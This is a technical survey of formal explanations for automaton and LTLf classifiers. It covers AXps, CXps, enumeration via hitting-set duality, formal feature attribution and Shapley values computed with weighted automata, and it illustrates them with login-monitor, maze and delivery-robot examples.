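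Allowing letters to be replaced by longer strings sometimes gives a better explanation. One automaton in the paper accepts only words whose second letter is *b* or *c*. It rejects *ceccd*, and if the length is fixed, the *e* in second position is an AXp by itself. If a freed letter may become any non-empty string, the *e* is no longer enough, because replacing the first letter with *ab* and each of the last three with *e* gives *abeeee*, which the automaton accepts. An AXp is now {2, 3}, which keeps the substring *ec*. This AXp has one more position than the original, but no accepted word contains *ec*, so the user can look for it anywhere in a word.

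Allowing more replacements generally makes a label harder to guarantee and easier to change. Every AXp under a wider set of allowed replacements contains an AXp under a narrower one, and every CXp under the narrower set contains a CXp under the wider one. The researchers concentrate on single-symbol replacements because the symbols left in place then show what is essential to the verdict. They need some restriction of this kind because, if any regular language could serve as an explanation, the most general explanation of an acceptance would be the classifier's whole language.

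### Finding one explanation

To find an AXp for an accepted trace, the program starts with every symbol in place and tries to free the positions one at a time. Each attempt produces a pattern such as ?*ff*, and a small automaton recognises the traces that match it. The program then uses the inclusion test to check whether the classifier accepts all of these traces. If it does, the position stays free. Otherwise, the program restores the original symbol. For a rejected trace, the program runs the same procedure on the complement of the classifier.

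On *fff*, if the first position is freed, the login monitor can be in state 0 or 1 after one event and in state 1 or 2 after two, but it must be in state 2 after three. The alarm is still certain, so the first position stays free. Freeing the second position as well would allow *ssf*, and freeing the third instead would allow *sfs*. Neither sequence raises the alarm, so both positions stay fixed as failures, and the result is {2, 3}. If the program had worked from right to left, it would have found {1, 2}.

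One pass is enough, because if the program cannot free a position at some point, it cannot free it later, when at least as much of the trace is free. The result is minimal, meaning that no other position can be freed, but it may not be the smallest AXp. For example, the monitor stays silent on six successes, and a set of kept positions guarantees silence if no two neighbouring positions are free. Working from left to right, the program finds {2, 4, 6}. If it tries to free positions 2 and 5 first, it finds {1, 3, 4, 6}, which has four positions although three are enough.

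For a DFA with *m* states, an alphabet of |Σ| symbols and a trace of *n* symbols, finding an AXp takes time proportional to

|Σ| × *m* × *n*²

The automaton for the pattern has *n* + 1 states, so the inclusion test explores at most *m*(*n* + 1) pairs of states, each with up to |Σ| transitions, and the program runs the test *n* times. For the login monitor and a trace of 100 events, this gives 3 × 3 × 100² = 90,000 steps, up to a constant factor. The bound also holds for the two wider kinds of replacement, which add at most one state to the pattern for each freed symbol. The same bound applies to finding a CXp. The program starts with every position free, restores the original symbols one at a time, and keeps a symbol restored if changes at the remaining free positions can still flip the label.

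This bound depends on having a DFA. Cuartas Granada and colleagues prove that finding even one AXp is PSPACE-hard if the rule is a regular expression and a freed symbol may become any string. In their proof, the empty set is sufficient only if the expression matches every string, and it is then the only AXp because no symbol has to be kept. A program that finds an AXp therefore also decides whether the expression matches every string, which is a PSPACE-complete problem. Converting the expression to a DFA first avoids this difficulty only if the DFA is not too large. For infinite traces and rules in temporal logic, Frenkel and Rutman Moshe show that checking whether a proposed explanation is correct is PSPACE-complete.

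A user might prefer the smallest explanation to one that just has no unnecessary positions. Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Label Cuts in Layered Automata*, study this choice for programs that fill in a sequence so that a given DFA accepts it. When such a program rules out a symbol at some position, it has to record an explanation, which is a set of earlier exclusions, such as "position 4 is not *b*", that force this step. Removing unnecessary exclusions one at a time takes polynomial time, but deciding whether there is an explanation within a given size is NP-complete, even for words of four symbols. This hardness result does not directly apply to finding the smallest AXp, because keeping a symbol in an AXp excludes all the alternatives at that position together.

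Experiments by Zhu and Yang suggest that searching for the smallest explanation often brings little benefit. On 250 generated cases, the one-at-a-time method left an average of 5.5 exclusions and took about 26 microseconds, while an exact method left 5.3 and took about 326 microseconds. The standard way of breaking the problem into smaller constraints left 22.2. The one-at-a-time and exact methods differed most on random automata with 12 states, where they left 4.8 and 4.0 exclusions respectively. The exact method is practical only for small automata, since its running time grows as 4 to the power of the number of states.

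### Listing all explanations

A user who sees only the explanation {1, 2} for *fff* may conclude that the third failure is irrelevant, and one who sees only {2, 3} may conclude that the first is irrelevant. Cuartas Granada and colleagues use the duality in a loop that lists all the explanations, so that none is favoured by accident.

The program keeps a list of the AXps and CXps found so far. In each round it proposes a minimal hitting set of the known CXps that does not contain a known AXp, and runs the inclusion test on it. If the set is sufficient, it must be an AXp, because removing any position would leave some known CXp without a hit. If the set is not sufficient, the free positions contain a CXp that is not yet on the list, and the program extracts it. The loop ends when there are no candidates left. For *fff* it can run as follows:

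| Round | Positions the program proposes to keep | Do they guarantee the alarm? | What the program adds to its list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | no | the CXp {2} |
| 2 | 2 | no | the CXp {1, 3} |
| 3 | 1, 2 | yes | the AXp {1, 2} |
| 4 | 2, 3 | yes | the AXp {2, 3} |
| 5 | no candidates left | | |

A SAT solver, which solves logical formulas, proposes the candidates. If it always proposes a smallest hitting set, the first AXp found is also the smallest. The loop can also run in reverse, proposing CXps and extracting AXps from the failures. A "warm start" often saves rounds by first testing each position alone and recording every single-position CXp. For *fff*, it finds {2} and makes the first round unnecessary.

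The list can be exponentially long. The paper's example is a rule for words of 26 letters in upper or lower case. The rule accepts a word if it has *ab* in the first two places, *cd* in the next two, or any other such pair up to *yz* in the last two. It rejects the alphabet in capitals, which contains none of these pairs. Changing one whole pair to lower case is enough for acceptance, so there are 13 CXps of two positions each. An AXp must fix exactly one capital from each pair to guarantee rejection, so there are 2¹³ = 8,192 AXps. The alphabet in lower case has 13 AXps and 8,192 CXps. A DFA for this rule needs fewer than 100 states.

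The problem also arises with practical rules. On a trace of 30 successes, the three-state login monitor raises no alarm. Each of the 29 pairs of neighbouring events is a CXp, since two failures there would set off the alarm. The AXps are the minimal sets of events that include at least one event from every such pair, and there are 4,410 of them. If the trace instead contained exactly one pair of neighbouring failures, the alarm would have a single AXp. A log with no alarm can therefore be much harder to explain in full than one with an alarm.

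### A score for each position

Thousands of AXps are too many to read, so Cuartas Granada and colleagues summarise them with *formal feature attribution*, which scores each position by the proportion of AXps that contain it. For *fff* the scores are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, because both AXps contain the second failure, while the first and third each appear in one. Shapley values, a measure from game theory, also score each position, but not by counting AXps.

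The paper illustrates the scores with a maze. A word is a series of moves, and the automaton accepts it if the moves lead to the exit without hitting a wall. One rejected path has 13 moves and eight AXps. One AXp is {13}, and the other seven contain two positions each.

| Move | AXps that contain it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.625 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.375 |
| 9 and 10 | 2 each | 0.25 |
| 7, 12 and 13 | 1 each | 0.125 |

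The researchers call the 11th move the most important for the rejection. They describe the scores as unbiased, which is true in that every AXp counts equally. But equal counting can give a low score to a move that is sufficient for rejection by itself. The last move is sufficient in this maze, since no path of 13 moves that ends with a step to the right reaches the exit. By the duality, every CXp must then contain the last move, so any correction of the same length has to change it. Yet it shares the lowest score in the table, because only one AXp contains it. The 11th move has five times that score, although keeping only that move unchanged does not guarantee rejection.

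The CXps are therefore more useful to a user who wants to repair the path. The smallest is {8, 11, 13}. If a freed move may become any non-empty series of moves, freeing the last one is enough, because its replacement can be long enough to lead back to the right route.

The scores also require the complete list of AXps, which may take too long to compute. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) studies how to approximate the scores when the computation has to stop early.

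### Compared with reading the automaton or counting edits

Cuartas Granada and colleagues use two families of rules to show why a user might need AXps. One is "the *n*-th symbol from the end is *a*", the general form of the rule about the tenth event from the end, whose DFA has 1,024 states and whose explanations each contain one position. The DFA has to distinguish all 2ⁿ possible endings because, if two traces differ in one of their last *n* symbols, adding some continuation to both moves that symbol to the *n*-th place from the end, where it determines whether the trace is accepted.

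This argument against reading the automaton does not apply to reading the rule in another form. For *n* = 3, the rule is the short regular expression `(a|b)*a(a|b)(a|b)`, and a user learns more from it than from any number of AXps. The AXps are more valuable if nobody has such an expression, for instance because a program learned the automaton from data.

The other family concerns edit distance, the fewest symbols that would have to change to get the other label. A user could ask for this number, and a program can compute it efficiently. The rule is "the word contains *n* consecutive *a*'s", and the rejected word consists of 2*n* *b*'s. Getting this word accepted would take *n* changes, but two positions are enough to explain the rejection. If positions 1 and *n* + 1 remain *b*, they leave two gaps of *n* − 1 symbols each, too short for *n* consecutive *a*'s. The paper's proof uses positions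 1 and *n* instead, but that pair leaves the last *n* positions free, and they could all become *a*. The argument holds with positions 1 and *n* + 1.

The login monitor is the case *n* = 2, with failures in place of *a*'s. Four successes in a row are two changes away from an alarm. Positions 1 and 3 explain why there is no alarm, as do positions 2 and 3 or positions 2 and 4. Positions 1 and 2 do not, because *ssff* has successes at both and still raises the alarm. With a monitor for ten consecutive failures and a trace of 20 successes, the user would need ten changes to raise the alarm, while each AXp has two positions.

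The contrast holds only if the length of the trace is fixed and the trace is short relative to *n*. If a freed symbol could become any non-empty string, a single free position could hold *n* failures, and the only AXp would be the whole trace. The trace of six successes is a counterexample to the proof's closing remark that every AXp for a word of *kn* *b*'s has *k* positions. With *n* = 2 and *k* = 3, {1, 3, 4, 6} is an AXp with four positions. Even when both conditions hold, a user may wonder why the explanation singles out the first and eleventh successes, when 54 other pairs in the same trace would do as well.

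### How far the enumeration scales

Cuartas Granada and colleagues measured how long it takes to list every explanation when a freed symbol may become any one symbol. They compared three versions of the loop on four kinds of data, with a limit of 600 seconds per run. One version proposes CXps, one proposes AXps, and one proposes AXps after a warm start.

Packet inspection software looks for malicious network traffic by matching the contents of packets against known patterns. The researchers combined 98 such patterns for the file transfer protocol FTP into one automaton with 30,590 states and about 2.75 million transitions. The inputs had between 4 and 2,557 symbols, averaging 156. The automaton is nondeterministic, and the software they used could not convert it to a DFA, so the polynomial bound for finding one AXp does not apply. They nevertheless report that the enumeration scaled to this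 size. The warm start made a large difference, and without it, proposing AXps was slower than proposing CXps.

The researchers built 64 random automata, each of which accepts any word that contains at least one of a few randomly chosen patterns, and tested them on words of 100 to 1,000 symbols. For accepted words, proposing AXps after a warm start was usually fastest, although proposing CXps did better on the hardest cases. Rejected words were much harder, for the same reason as the trace of 30 successes. A long word without any of the patterns usually has many separate places where changing a few symbols would create one, and the number of AXps grows exponentially with the number of such places. In the runs that reached the time limit, the version that proposes AXps had found on average about 52,000 AXps and 540 CXps, while the version that proposes CXps had found 254 AXps and one CXp.

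The 810 sequences in this test came from 25 datasets of real DNA and contained known motifs, which are recurring patterns with a presumed biological function. They were 62 to 2,000 symbols long, averaging 1,246. The warm start again gave the best results.

The researchers generated 861 mazes, from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 cells, and made between one and five random changes to a correct path through each. About 1,000 of the resulting problems reached the time limit, which is almost a quarter of them if each maze had five altered paths, as the appendix describes. The warm start did not help on the mazes.

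Apart from the packet-inspection automaton, the automata had between 10 and 2,500 states. Over all the tests, a trace had on average 50 AXps and 255 CXps, of which 8 consisted of a single position. The average times were 24.0 seconds for the version that proposes CXps, 21.6 for the one that proposes AXps and 19.4 with a warm start. These averages include only the runs that finished, so they understate the time a typical request takes, especially for mazes and long rejected words. They are also times for computing the complete list of explanations, whereas finding a single AXp takes only *n* inclusion tests.

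Wider replacements made the mazes harder because there were more explanations to list. When a freed move could become any non-empty series of moves, the runs that finished had only 5 or 6 AXps on average but between about 580 and 3,340 CXps, depending on the version of the loop. Proposing CXps was clearly the best strategy here.

Cuartas Granada and colleagues did not test whether people find the explanations meaningful, which they say was not the purpose of the experiments. There is some reason to doubt it, because an AXp contained 11 positions on average and a CXp 15, so even one explanation may take some effort to read, and a typical trace had dozens. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in the social sciences, reports that people ask for contrastive explanations and find complete ones too demanding. This favours showing a user a CXp first.

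The survey describes a contrastive explanation as the difference between two cases, but a CXp lists only the positions that have to change, not the new symbols. The program can supply the symbols without extra computation, because the inclusion test that establishes a CXp also returns a witness. For the CXp {2} of *fff*, the witness could be *fsf*, which shows the user that a success between the other two failures would have prevented the alarm.

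## How much each symbol contributed, measured by Shapley values

Formal feature attribution requires the full list of AXps, but Shapley values score each position without it. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a game's winnings among cooperating players. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a widely used method for explaining machine-learning models, treats the input features as the players and the model's output as the winnings. Exact values are NP-hard to compute for many models, but Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* that computing them for automata takes polynomial time, even when neighbouring events depend on each other.

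### The definition, and three failures

Suppose a program hides some events of a trace and fills the gaps with random ones, so that the classifier raises the alarm with some probability. Revealing one more event changes this probability by an amount that depends on which events were already visible, so the Shapley value of an event is the average change from revealing it, taken over all orders in which the program could reveal the events. The random events come from a *background distribution*, which the user has to choose and which assigns a probability to each possible trace.

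For a trace of *n* symbols, let v(S) be the probability of an alarm when the positions in S keep their symbols and the background distribution fills the rest. The Shapley value of position *i* is

φ(*i*) = sum over all sets S without *i* of |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! × [v(S with *i* added) − v(S)]

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the positions in S come before *i*.

In the example of *fff* and the login monitor, we assume each hidden event is equally likely to be *f*, *s* or *r*. Five of the 27 three-event traces raise the alarm (*fff*, *ffs*, *ffr*, *sff* and *rff*), so the base rate is 5/27.

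| Positions kept | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an alarm | 5/27 | 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

For position 2 the formula gives

1/3 × (5/9 − 5/27) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/6 × (1 − 1/3) + 1/3 × (1 − 1/3) = 46/81

The first and third failures get 10/81 each. The three values add up to 22/27, the difference between the certain alarm on *fff* and the base rate. Shapley values always add up this way, a property called *efficiency*.

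### Why the ratio differs from formal feature attribution

The second failure gets 4.6 times the score of the first, but only twice the score under formal feature attribution, as Cuartas Granada and colleagues define it.

Most of this difference remains even without randomness. If the program fills every gap with a success instead of a random event, the alarm goes off exactly when the visible failures include an AXp, {1, 2} or {2, 3}. The three failures can be revealed in six orders. The second failure completes an AXp in four of them. The first completes one only in the order 2, 1, 3, because otherwise either the second failure is still hidden or the third has already set off the alarm. The values are therefore 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, a ratio of 4. Formal feature attribution counts only how many AXps contain a position. The Shapley value also reflects the fact that the first and third failures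 can replace each other, which lowers the value of each. Filling the gaps with random events raises the ratio from 4 to 4.6.

### Summing over every subset in polynomial time

A trace of 100 events has 2⁹⁹ subsets that leave out a given position, and each v(S) is itself an average over a huge number of traces. Marzouk and de la Higuera avoid both sums by using *weighted automata*, which output a number instead of "yes" or "no". A weighted automaton with *m* states consists of a starting vector α, a final vector β and an *m* × *m* matrix A for each symbol. Its output on a trace *w* is

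α × A(*w*₁) × A(*w*₂) × … × A(*w*ₙ) × β

Every DFA is a special case. For the login monitor, α is (1, 0, 0) and β is (0, 0, 1). The matrix for a symbol has a 1 in row *p* and column *q* if the symbol leads from state *p* to state *q*, and a 0 otherwise. Multiplying the matrices is equivalent to following the trace's path, and the output is 1 for an alarm and 0 for none.

To sum the outputs over all traces of a given length, a program first adds the matrices of all symbols. For the login monitor, the sum has the rows (2, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 3). Multiplying (1, 0, 0) by this matrix three times gives (2, 1, 0), then (6, 2, 1), then (16, 6, 5). The last vector counts the traces of length three that end in each state, so 5 of the 27 traces raise an alarm.

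The sum over subsets becomes manageable because the weight of a subset depends only on its size. If events are independent, the program can go through the trace from left to right and treat each position in two ways. To keep the position, it multiplies by the matrix of the actual symbol. To free it, it multiplies by the average of all the matrices, weighted by the symbols' probabilities. After each position it adds together all vectors with the same number of kept positions, so it never holds more than *n* + 1 vectors. It does this once with position *i* free and once with it kept. For the second failure in *fff*, it gets these totals:

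| Other positions kept | Sum of v, position 2 free | Sum of v, position 2 kept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5/27 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the differences by the weights again gives 46/81. With a DFA, computing one score takes time proportional to |Σ| × *m* × *n*², the same bound as for finding one AXp. For the trace of 30 successes, computing the 30 Shapley values is much less work than listing the 4,410 AXps.

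Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, use a more general construction. They write a subset as a pattern with placeholders for the free positions. One weighted automaton assigns each pattern its Shapley weight. Others combine the pattern with a random trace and run the classifier on the result. Matrix operations then sum over all patterns and traces. Multiplying the complexities they list for the individual operations gives a theoretical bound on running time that grows with the ninth power of the trace's length. They acknowledge that they did not try to optimise the construction.

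Implementations should use the formula in this 2025 paper, because the weights printed in the 2024 paper are wrong. On *fff*, they would give 14/81, 41/81 and 14/81, which add up to 23/27 instead of 22/27. The proof still holds, since correct weights for each subset size are just as easy to compute.

### When events depend on each other

In a real log, one failed login often follows another. When events depend on each other like this, we can fill in the hidden events in several reasonable ways, which lead to different scores. *Conditional* Shapley values use only random traces that agree with the visible events. *Interventional* values draw the hidden events without regard to the visible ones. *Baseline* values copy them from one fixed reference trace.

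Suppose a log contains only *ff* and *ss*, equally often, and a classifier accepts any trace whose first event is a failure. On *ff*, the interventional values are 1/2 for the first event and 0 for the second, because the classifier ignores the second event. The conditional values are 1/4 each, because in this log seeing the second event reveals the first. An engineer who wants to know which events the automaton's decision depends on needs the interventional values.

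Conditional values are also harder to compute. The program has to divide by the probability that a random trace agrees with the visible events, and weighted automata can add and multiply but cannot, in general, divide. Marzouk and de la Higuera solve this for *Markov chains*, in which the probability of each event depends only on the event before it. For the pattern *f*?*f*?*s*, the probability of agreement is

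P(*f* first) × P(*f* third, given *f* first) × P(*s* fifth, given *f* third)

Each factor involves only two neighbouring visible events, so an automaton can track just the last visible symbol and its position, and divide by each factor in turn. This takes roughly *n*² × |Σ| states, whereas tracking the whole pattern would take exponentially many. The proof assumes that every probability in the chain is above zero, which rules out division by zero.

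The two papers together give the following results for weighted automata.

| Variant | Independent events | Markov chain | Finite dataset | Hidden Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Conditional | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard | #P-hard |

A *hidden Markov model* adds unobserved states, such as "the user has forgotten the password", that influence the events. #P-hard problems are at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Computing baseline values requires only the reference trace and takes polynomial time. A user cannot, in general, compute conditional values efficiently from a raw log, but can do so after fitting a Markov chain to it.

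Marzouk and colleagues also prove polynomial time bounds for computing *global* interventional and baseline values, which average a position's score over all traces. The global interventional values are of little use to someone studying a whole rule, because positive and negative scores cancel. By efficiency, the scores for each trace add up to its output minus the average output, and this difference averages to zero over all traces. If events are independent, every position's global interventional value is zero.

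### Models for which the computation is hard

Efficiency also explains why exact values are hard to compute for some neural networks. Subtracting the sum of one trace's scores from the network's output gives the share of traces of that length that the network accepts, and so shows whether it accepts any. This emptiness test is quick for an automaton, but Marzouk and colleagues prove it NP-hard for recurrent networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero. Their proof encodes the problem of finding a string that differs from each of several given strings in at most *k* places. Computing interventional values for these networks is therefore NP-hard even if all events are independent.

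Baseline values, the simplest variant, are also hard to compute for these networks, for networks with sigmoid units and for groups of decision trees that vote on a label. If the trees' outputs are added up instead, as in regression, the values can be computed in polynomial time, because a sum of trees can be turned into a sum of weighted automata. A vote adds a threshold, and DISC's final choice of a label is a similar step, so the polynomial bounds cover each of its automata but not that choice.

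For traces of a fixed length, a weighted automaton is a *tensor train*, a chain of number tables that a program joins by matrix multiplication. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, show that parallel processors can compute interventional values for tensor trains quickly by multiplying neighbouring pairs of matrices at the same time. A chain of 100 matrices takes seven rounds. If the tables form an arbitrary network instead of a chain, the problem is #P-hard. They also show that for neural networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, exact values are hard to compute even with a single hidden layer, but take polynomial time if the width of the layers is fixed.

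The results for weighted automata are theoretical. Marzouk and de la Higuera write that their proof can readily be turned into a practical algorithm, while the checklist in the paper on the many Shapley values marks code and experimental results as "not applicable". It is therefore unclear how the method would perform on an automaton as large as the packet-inspection one, which has 30,590 states.

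### What a user learns from the score

The same monitor and trace can produce very different scores depending on how common failures are assumed to be. The table gives the values for *fff* under three such assumptions, with independent events.

| Probability of a failure | Base rate of alarms | First and third failure, each | Second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0002 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| 1/3 | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.568 |
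| 90% | 0.891 | 0.005 | 0.100 |

When failures are common, an alarm is likely anyway, so there is little left to divide among the events. Using a reference trace can change even the ranking. With *sfs* as the reference, the baseline values for *fff* are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. The second failure belongs to both AXps, and changing it alone would prevent the alarm, but its value is 0 because the reference also has a failure in that position. A user therefore needs to know the background distribution to interpret a Shapley value.

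A high score does not guarantee the label either. With uniform random events, the second failure in *fff* has by far the highest score, but keeping only that failure leaves the probability of an alarm at 5/9. On *sfs*, where the monitor raises no alarm, the failure in the middle scores 16/81 and each success −31/162. The failure's score is slightly the largest in absolute value, yet the failure belongs to no AXp and no CXp. Its score is positive because a failure in the middle makes an alarm more likely when its neighbours are unknown, but this does not explain why this trace raised no alarm. Marzouk and de la Higuera acknowledge that other researchers have repeatedly disputed whether SHAP scores have the properties an explanation should have.

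A user who needs a guarantee can still use the scores to decide which AXp to look for. The one-pass search for an AXp works with any order of positions, so the program can try to free those with the lowest absolute scores first.

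## Explaining the verdict of a temporal-logic formula

A user could explain why a trace satisfies or violates an LTLf formula by translating the formula into a DFA and explaining the DFA's decision, but the DFA may be far larger than the formula. Explanations that list positions are also often too coarse for LTLf traces, because several *propositions* can be true at the same step. For instance, a delivery robot can have a new request and a low battery at the same time. Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces*, therefore explain a verdict by naming individual propositions at individual steps.

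### Learning a formula from labelled traces

In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) learn a smallest formula that is true of every positive example and false of every negative one. Their program uses a SAT solver to check whether a formula with one subformula fits the examples, then whether one with two subformulas does, and so on. The solver's variables describe which operator or proposition stands at each place in the formula, and whether each subformula is true at each step of each example. If no trace is both a positive and a negative example, some formula always fits, because a long enough formula can spell out every difference between the two sets. Such a formula would only restate the data, so Neider and Gavran look for a smallest one.

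Their examples are infinite traces that end in a repeating loop. *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic* (Camacho and McIlraith, 2019) solves the same problem for finite traces. There, a formula's size is the number of operators and literals in it, where a literal is a proposition or its negation, so the login monitor's rule, "eventually (*f* and next *f*)", has size 5. Suppose a learner gets only the trace *ff*, which should raise the alarm, and the traces *fs* and *s*, which should not. Four formulas of size 2 fit these examples: "next *f*", "always *f*", "next not *s*" and "always not *s*". The solver may return any of them, although both "next" formulas are true of the trace *sff* and both "always" formulas are false of it. Two more examples, *sff* with an alarm and *sfs* without one, rule out all four.

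Even an accurate formula may not describe what the user had in mind. In one experiment by Camacho and McIlraith, an agent shipped five orders in one of four fixed sequences, and the learner had to tell one sequence from the other three. A neural network was 96% accurate with three examples of each sequence and 99.8% accurate with ten. The formulas did about as well, and learning one took about 0.1 seconds. One formula with a perfect score was "order 5 has not shipped, until four stacks are available". It separates the four sequences because of the way stacks work in this domain, but it doesn't describe the sequence itself. An explanation of its verdict could therefore mention available stacks, even though the user defined the behaviours by the order of shipping.

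Camacho and McIlraith argue that learning a formula takes fewer examples than learning an automaton. Their learner needed 5 to 11 examples for each of six small formulas, while the smallest sets of examples that determine the corresponding DFAs contain 22 to 42. The comparison somewhat favors formulas, because an oracle chose the examples and confirmed when the learner had found the right formula.

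Searching for a smallest formula becomes slow as formulas and samples grow. Camacho and McIlraith's program needed much more time for formulas larger than size 8. Neider and Gavran's program often ran out of time on samples with a total length above about 2,000, equivalent to 200 traces of length ten. Neider and Gavran then built a second learner that finds small formulas for subsets of the examples and combines them in a decision tree. With its default settings, it finished all 192 test samples in 21 seconds on average, and its formulas were on average 1.41 times as large as the first learner's.

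Both methods require a formula that fits every example, so a few wrong labels can force them to search for a much longer one. In *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019) tolerate errors by giving each formula a probability, which falls with each trace it misclassifies and each extra part it contains. They then use a random search to look for formulas with high probability. When a quarter of the traces had wrong labels, the resulting formulas still classified more than 90% of the original traces correctly on average. Neider and Gavran's program found no formula once 10% of the traces had wrong labels. Without wrong labels, the random search took at most 4.7 seconds, while Neider and Gavran's program exceeded a limit of five minutes in 202 of 360 cases.

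These tests favoured the random search because the rules it had to find all came from the seven templates it uses, such as "always *p*" or "*p* until *q*". The search considers only these templates and conjunctions of formulas from a single template. On 24 traces from a simulated air-combat exercise, it found ten formulas that each misclassified one trace. It could not find the expert's rule, because that rule combined different templates.

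Kim and colleagues call the learned formula itself a "contrastive explanation" because it is true of one set of traces and false of the other. This explanation is global, unlike a CXp. In *Learning Interpretable Classifiers for PDDL Planning*, Lequen (2024) learns formulas of a richer logic that can generalise from small planning problems to new ones, and shows that this learning problem is NP-hard. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) cites other learners, including some that run on graphics processors.

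### Locking and unlocking observations

An *observation* records whether one proposition is true or false at one step. Fionda and colleagues *lock* an observation by fixing its value, and *unlock* it by letting its value change. An AXp is then a minimal set of observations to lock to guarantee the verdict, and a CXp is a minimal set to unlock to make the opposite verdict possible. The researchers prove that these definitions agree with the usual ones for a classifier with one yes-or-no feature for each proposition at each step, so the hitting-set duality between AXps and CXps still holds.

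Under these definitions, the absence of an event can be a reason. The login monitor raises no alarm on *sfs*. Over positions, the only AXp consists of the first and third symbols, both successes. Over observations, the only AXp is "no failure at the first step and no failure at the third". This is more precise, since the monitor would still have raised no alarm if a password reset had replaced either success.

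A CXp over observations is also more informative than one over positions, because it determines the new trace. An observation has only two possible values, so the user gets the new trace by reversing every observation in the CXp.

Reasons of this kind depend on a complete log. Camacho and McIlraith explicitly assume that their traces are complete, so anything the log does not record counts as false. If a sensor missed a delivery, an explanation could include "no delivery" as a reason for a violation that never happened.

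### A delivery robot with two requests

Fionda and colleagues' main example is a delivery agent that must eventually serve every request and must charge at the step right after a low battery. As a formula, this is "always (if request, then eventually delivery), and always (if low battery, then next charging)". The agent violates the formula on the following trace, whose steps are numbered from 0.

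| Step | Request | Delivery | Low battery | Charging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | no | no | no |
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no |

For traces of two steps, the formula amounts to four conditions:

- If there is a request at 0, there is a delivery at 0 or 1.
- If there is a request at 1, there is a delivery at 1.
- If the battery is low at 0, the agent charges at 1.
- The battery is not low at 1, because "next" is false at the last step.

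The trace meets only the third condition. Each of the other three gives one AXp, which contains just the observations that make the condition fail:

- low battery at 1
- request at 1, no delivery at 1
- request at 0, no delivery at 0, no delivery at 1

There are no other AXps. If the locked observations do not force any of the conditions to fail, setting every unlocked request and low battery to "no" and every unlocked delivery and charging to "yes" satisfies all four conditions at once.

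By duality, the CXps are the minimal sets that share an observation with every AXp. They all contain the low battery at 1, because it is an AXp by itself. Adding "no delivery at 1" completes one CXp, because it belongs to both remaining AXps. The other two CXps instead add the request at 1 and either the request at 0 or "no delivery at 0".

| CXp | What would have satisfied the formula |
|---|---|
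| low battery at 1, no delivery at 1 | the battery is not low at 1, and the agent delivers at 1 |
| low battery at 1, request at 1, request at 0 | the battery is not low at 1, and nobody makes a request |
| low battery at 1, request at 1, no delivery at 0 | the battery is not low at 1, the agent delivers at 0, and nobody makes a request at 1 |

An explanation over positions treats each step as a single symbol, one of 16 possible combinations of the four propositions. Step 1 is then the only AXp and the only CXp, so a user would learn that something was wrong at step 1, but not that both the battery and the deliveries were at fault.

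The first CXp requires two changes and the other two require three each. All three are minimal, because making only some of the changes in any of them would not change the verdict. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe use a stricter definition for infinite traces, under which a minimal contrastive explanation is a trace with a different verdict at the smallest possible distance from the original. If distance is the number of reversed observations, only the first CXp is minimal under this definition.

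A program can explain why a trace satisfies a formula by explaining why the trace violates the negated formula. Suppose the agent receives a request at time 0 and delivers at time 1, and nothing else happens. The only AXp is "delivery at 1, no low battery at 0, no low battery at 1". Each of these three observations is also a CXp by itself, so reversing any one of them would make the trace violate the formula.

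### Causes, and the fixed length of the trace

Using Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation, Meng and Alrajeh in 2025 defined the cause of a violation as a minimal set of observations whose reversal makes the trace satisfy the formula. Fionda and colleagues prove that these causes are exactly the CXps. Unlocking a set of observations lets a program reverse any part of it. If the set is a CXp, reversing only part of it can't change the verdict, so the program has to reverse all of it, and the set is a cause. The same argument in reverse shows that every cause is a CXp. A user who computes causes can therefore obtain the AXps from them by duality.

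Meng studied the causes of violations in order to repair specifications, in *Revisiting Causality of Violations to LTL Formulae in Counterexamples*, a project report at Imperial College London supervised by Alrajeh. Some programs build a controller automatically from temporal formulas. When no controller can meet the formulas, a repair program has to learn from traces that violate them. Meng argues that the repair would converge faster if the program were given the exact cause of each violation.

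Causes match CXps only if the trace keeps its length, which also limits the changes an explanation can include. All three CXps for the delivery agent require that the battery not be low at step 1. None can include the natural remedy of charging the agent afterwards, because the trace has no step 2.

Suppose the log contained a third step at which nothing happened. A low battery at 1 would no longer guarantee a violation, and the AXp would become "low battery at 1, no charging at 2". The paper's introduction gives this as the reason for the violation, although the trace in the formal example has only two steps. There would be eight CXps instead of three. One of them is "no charging at 2, no delivery at 2", which means that the agent could have avoided the violation by charging and delivering at the last step.

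The explanations also depend on how a tool defines "next". Meng uses the weak version, which is always true at the last step. A low battery at the end of the two-step trace is then not a violation, so only the two AXps about deliveries remain, and the simplest CXp is "no delivery at 1" alone. Two programs could therefore give different results for the same formula and trace even if neither has a bug.

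### Finding explanations with a logic program

Checking whether a locked set guarantees the verdict of a formula is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The proof uses traces with a single step, which shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ways to combine propositions at one step, not from the temporal operators. With a DFA the same check takes polynomial time, but the bound grows with the size of the alphabet, and 15 propositions already give 2¹⁵ = 32,768 symbols.

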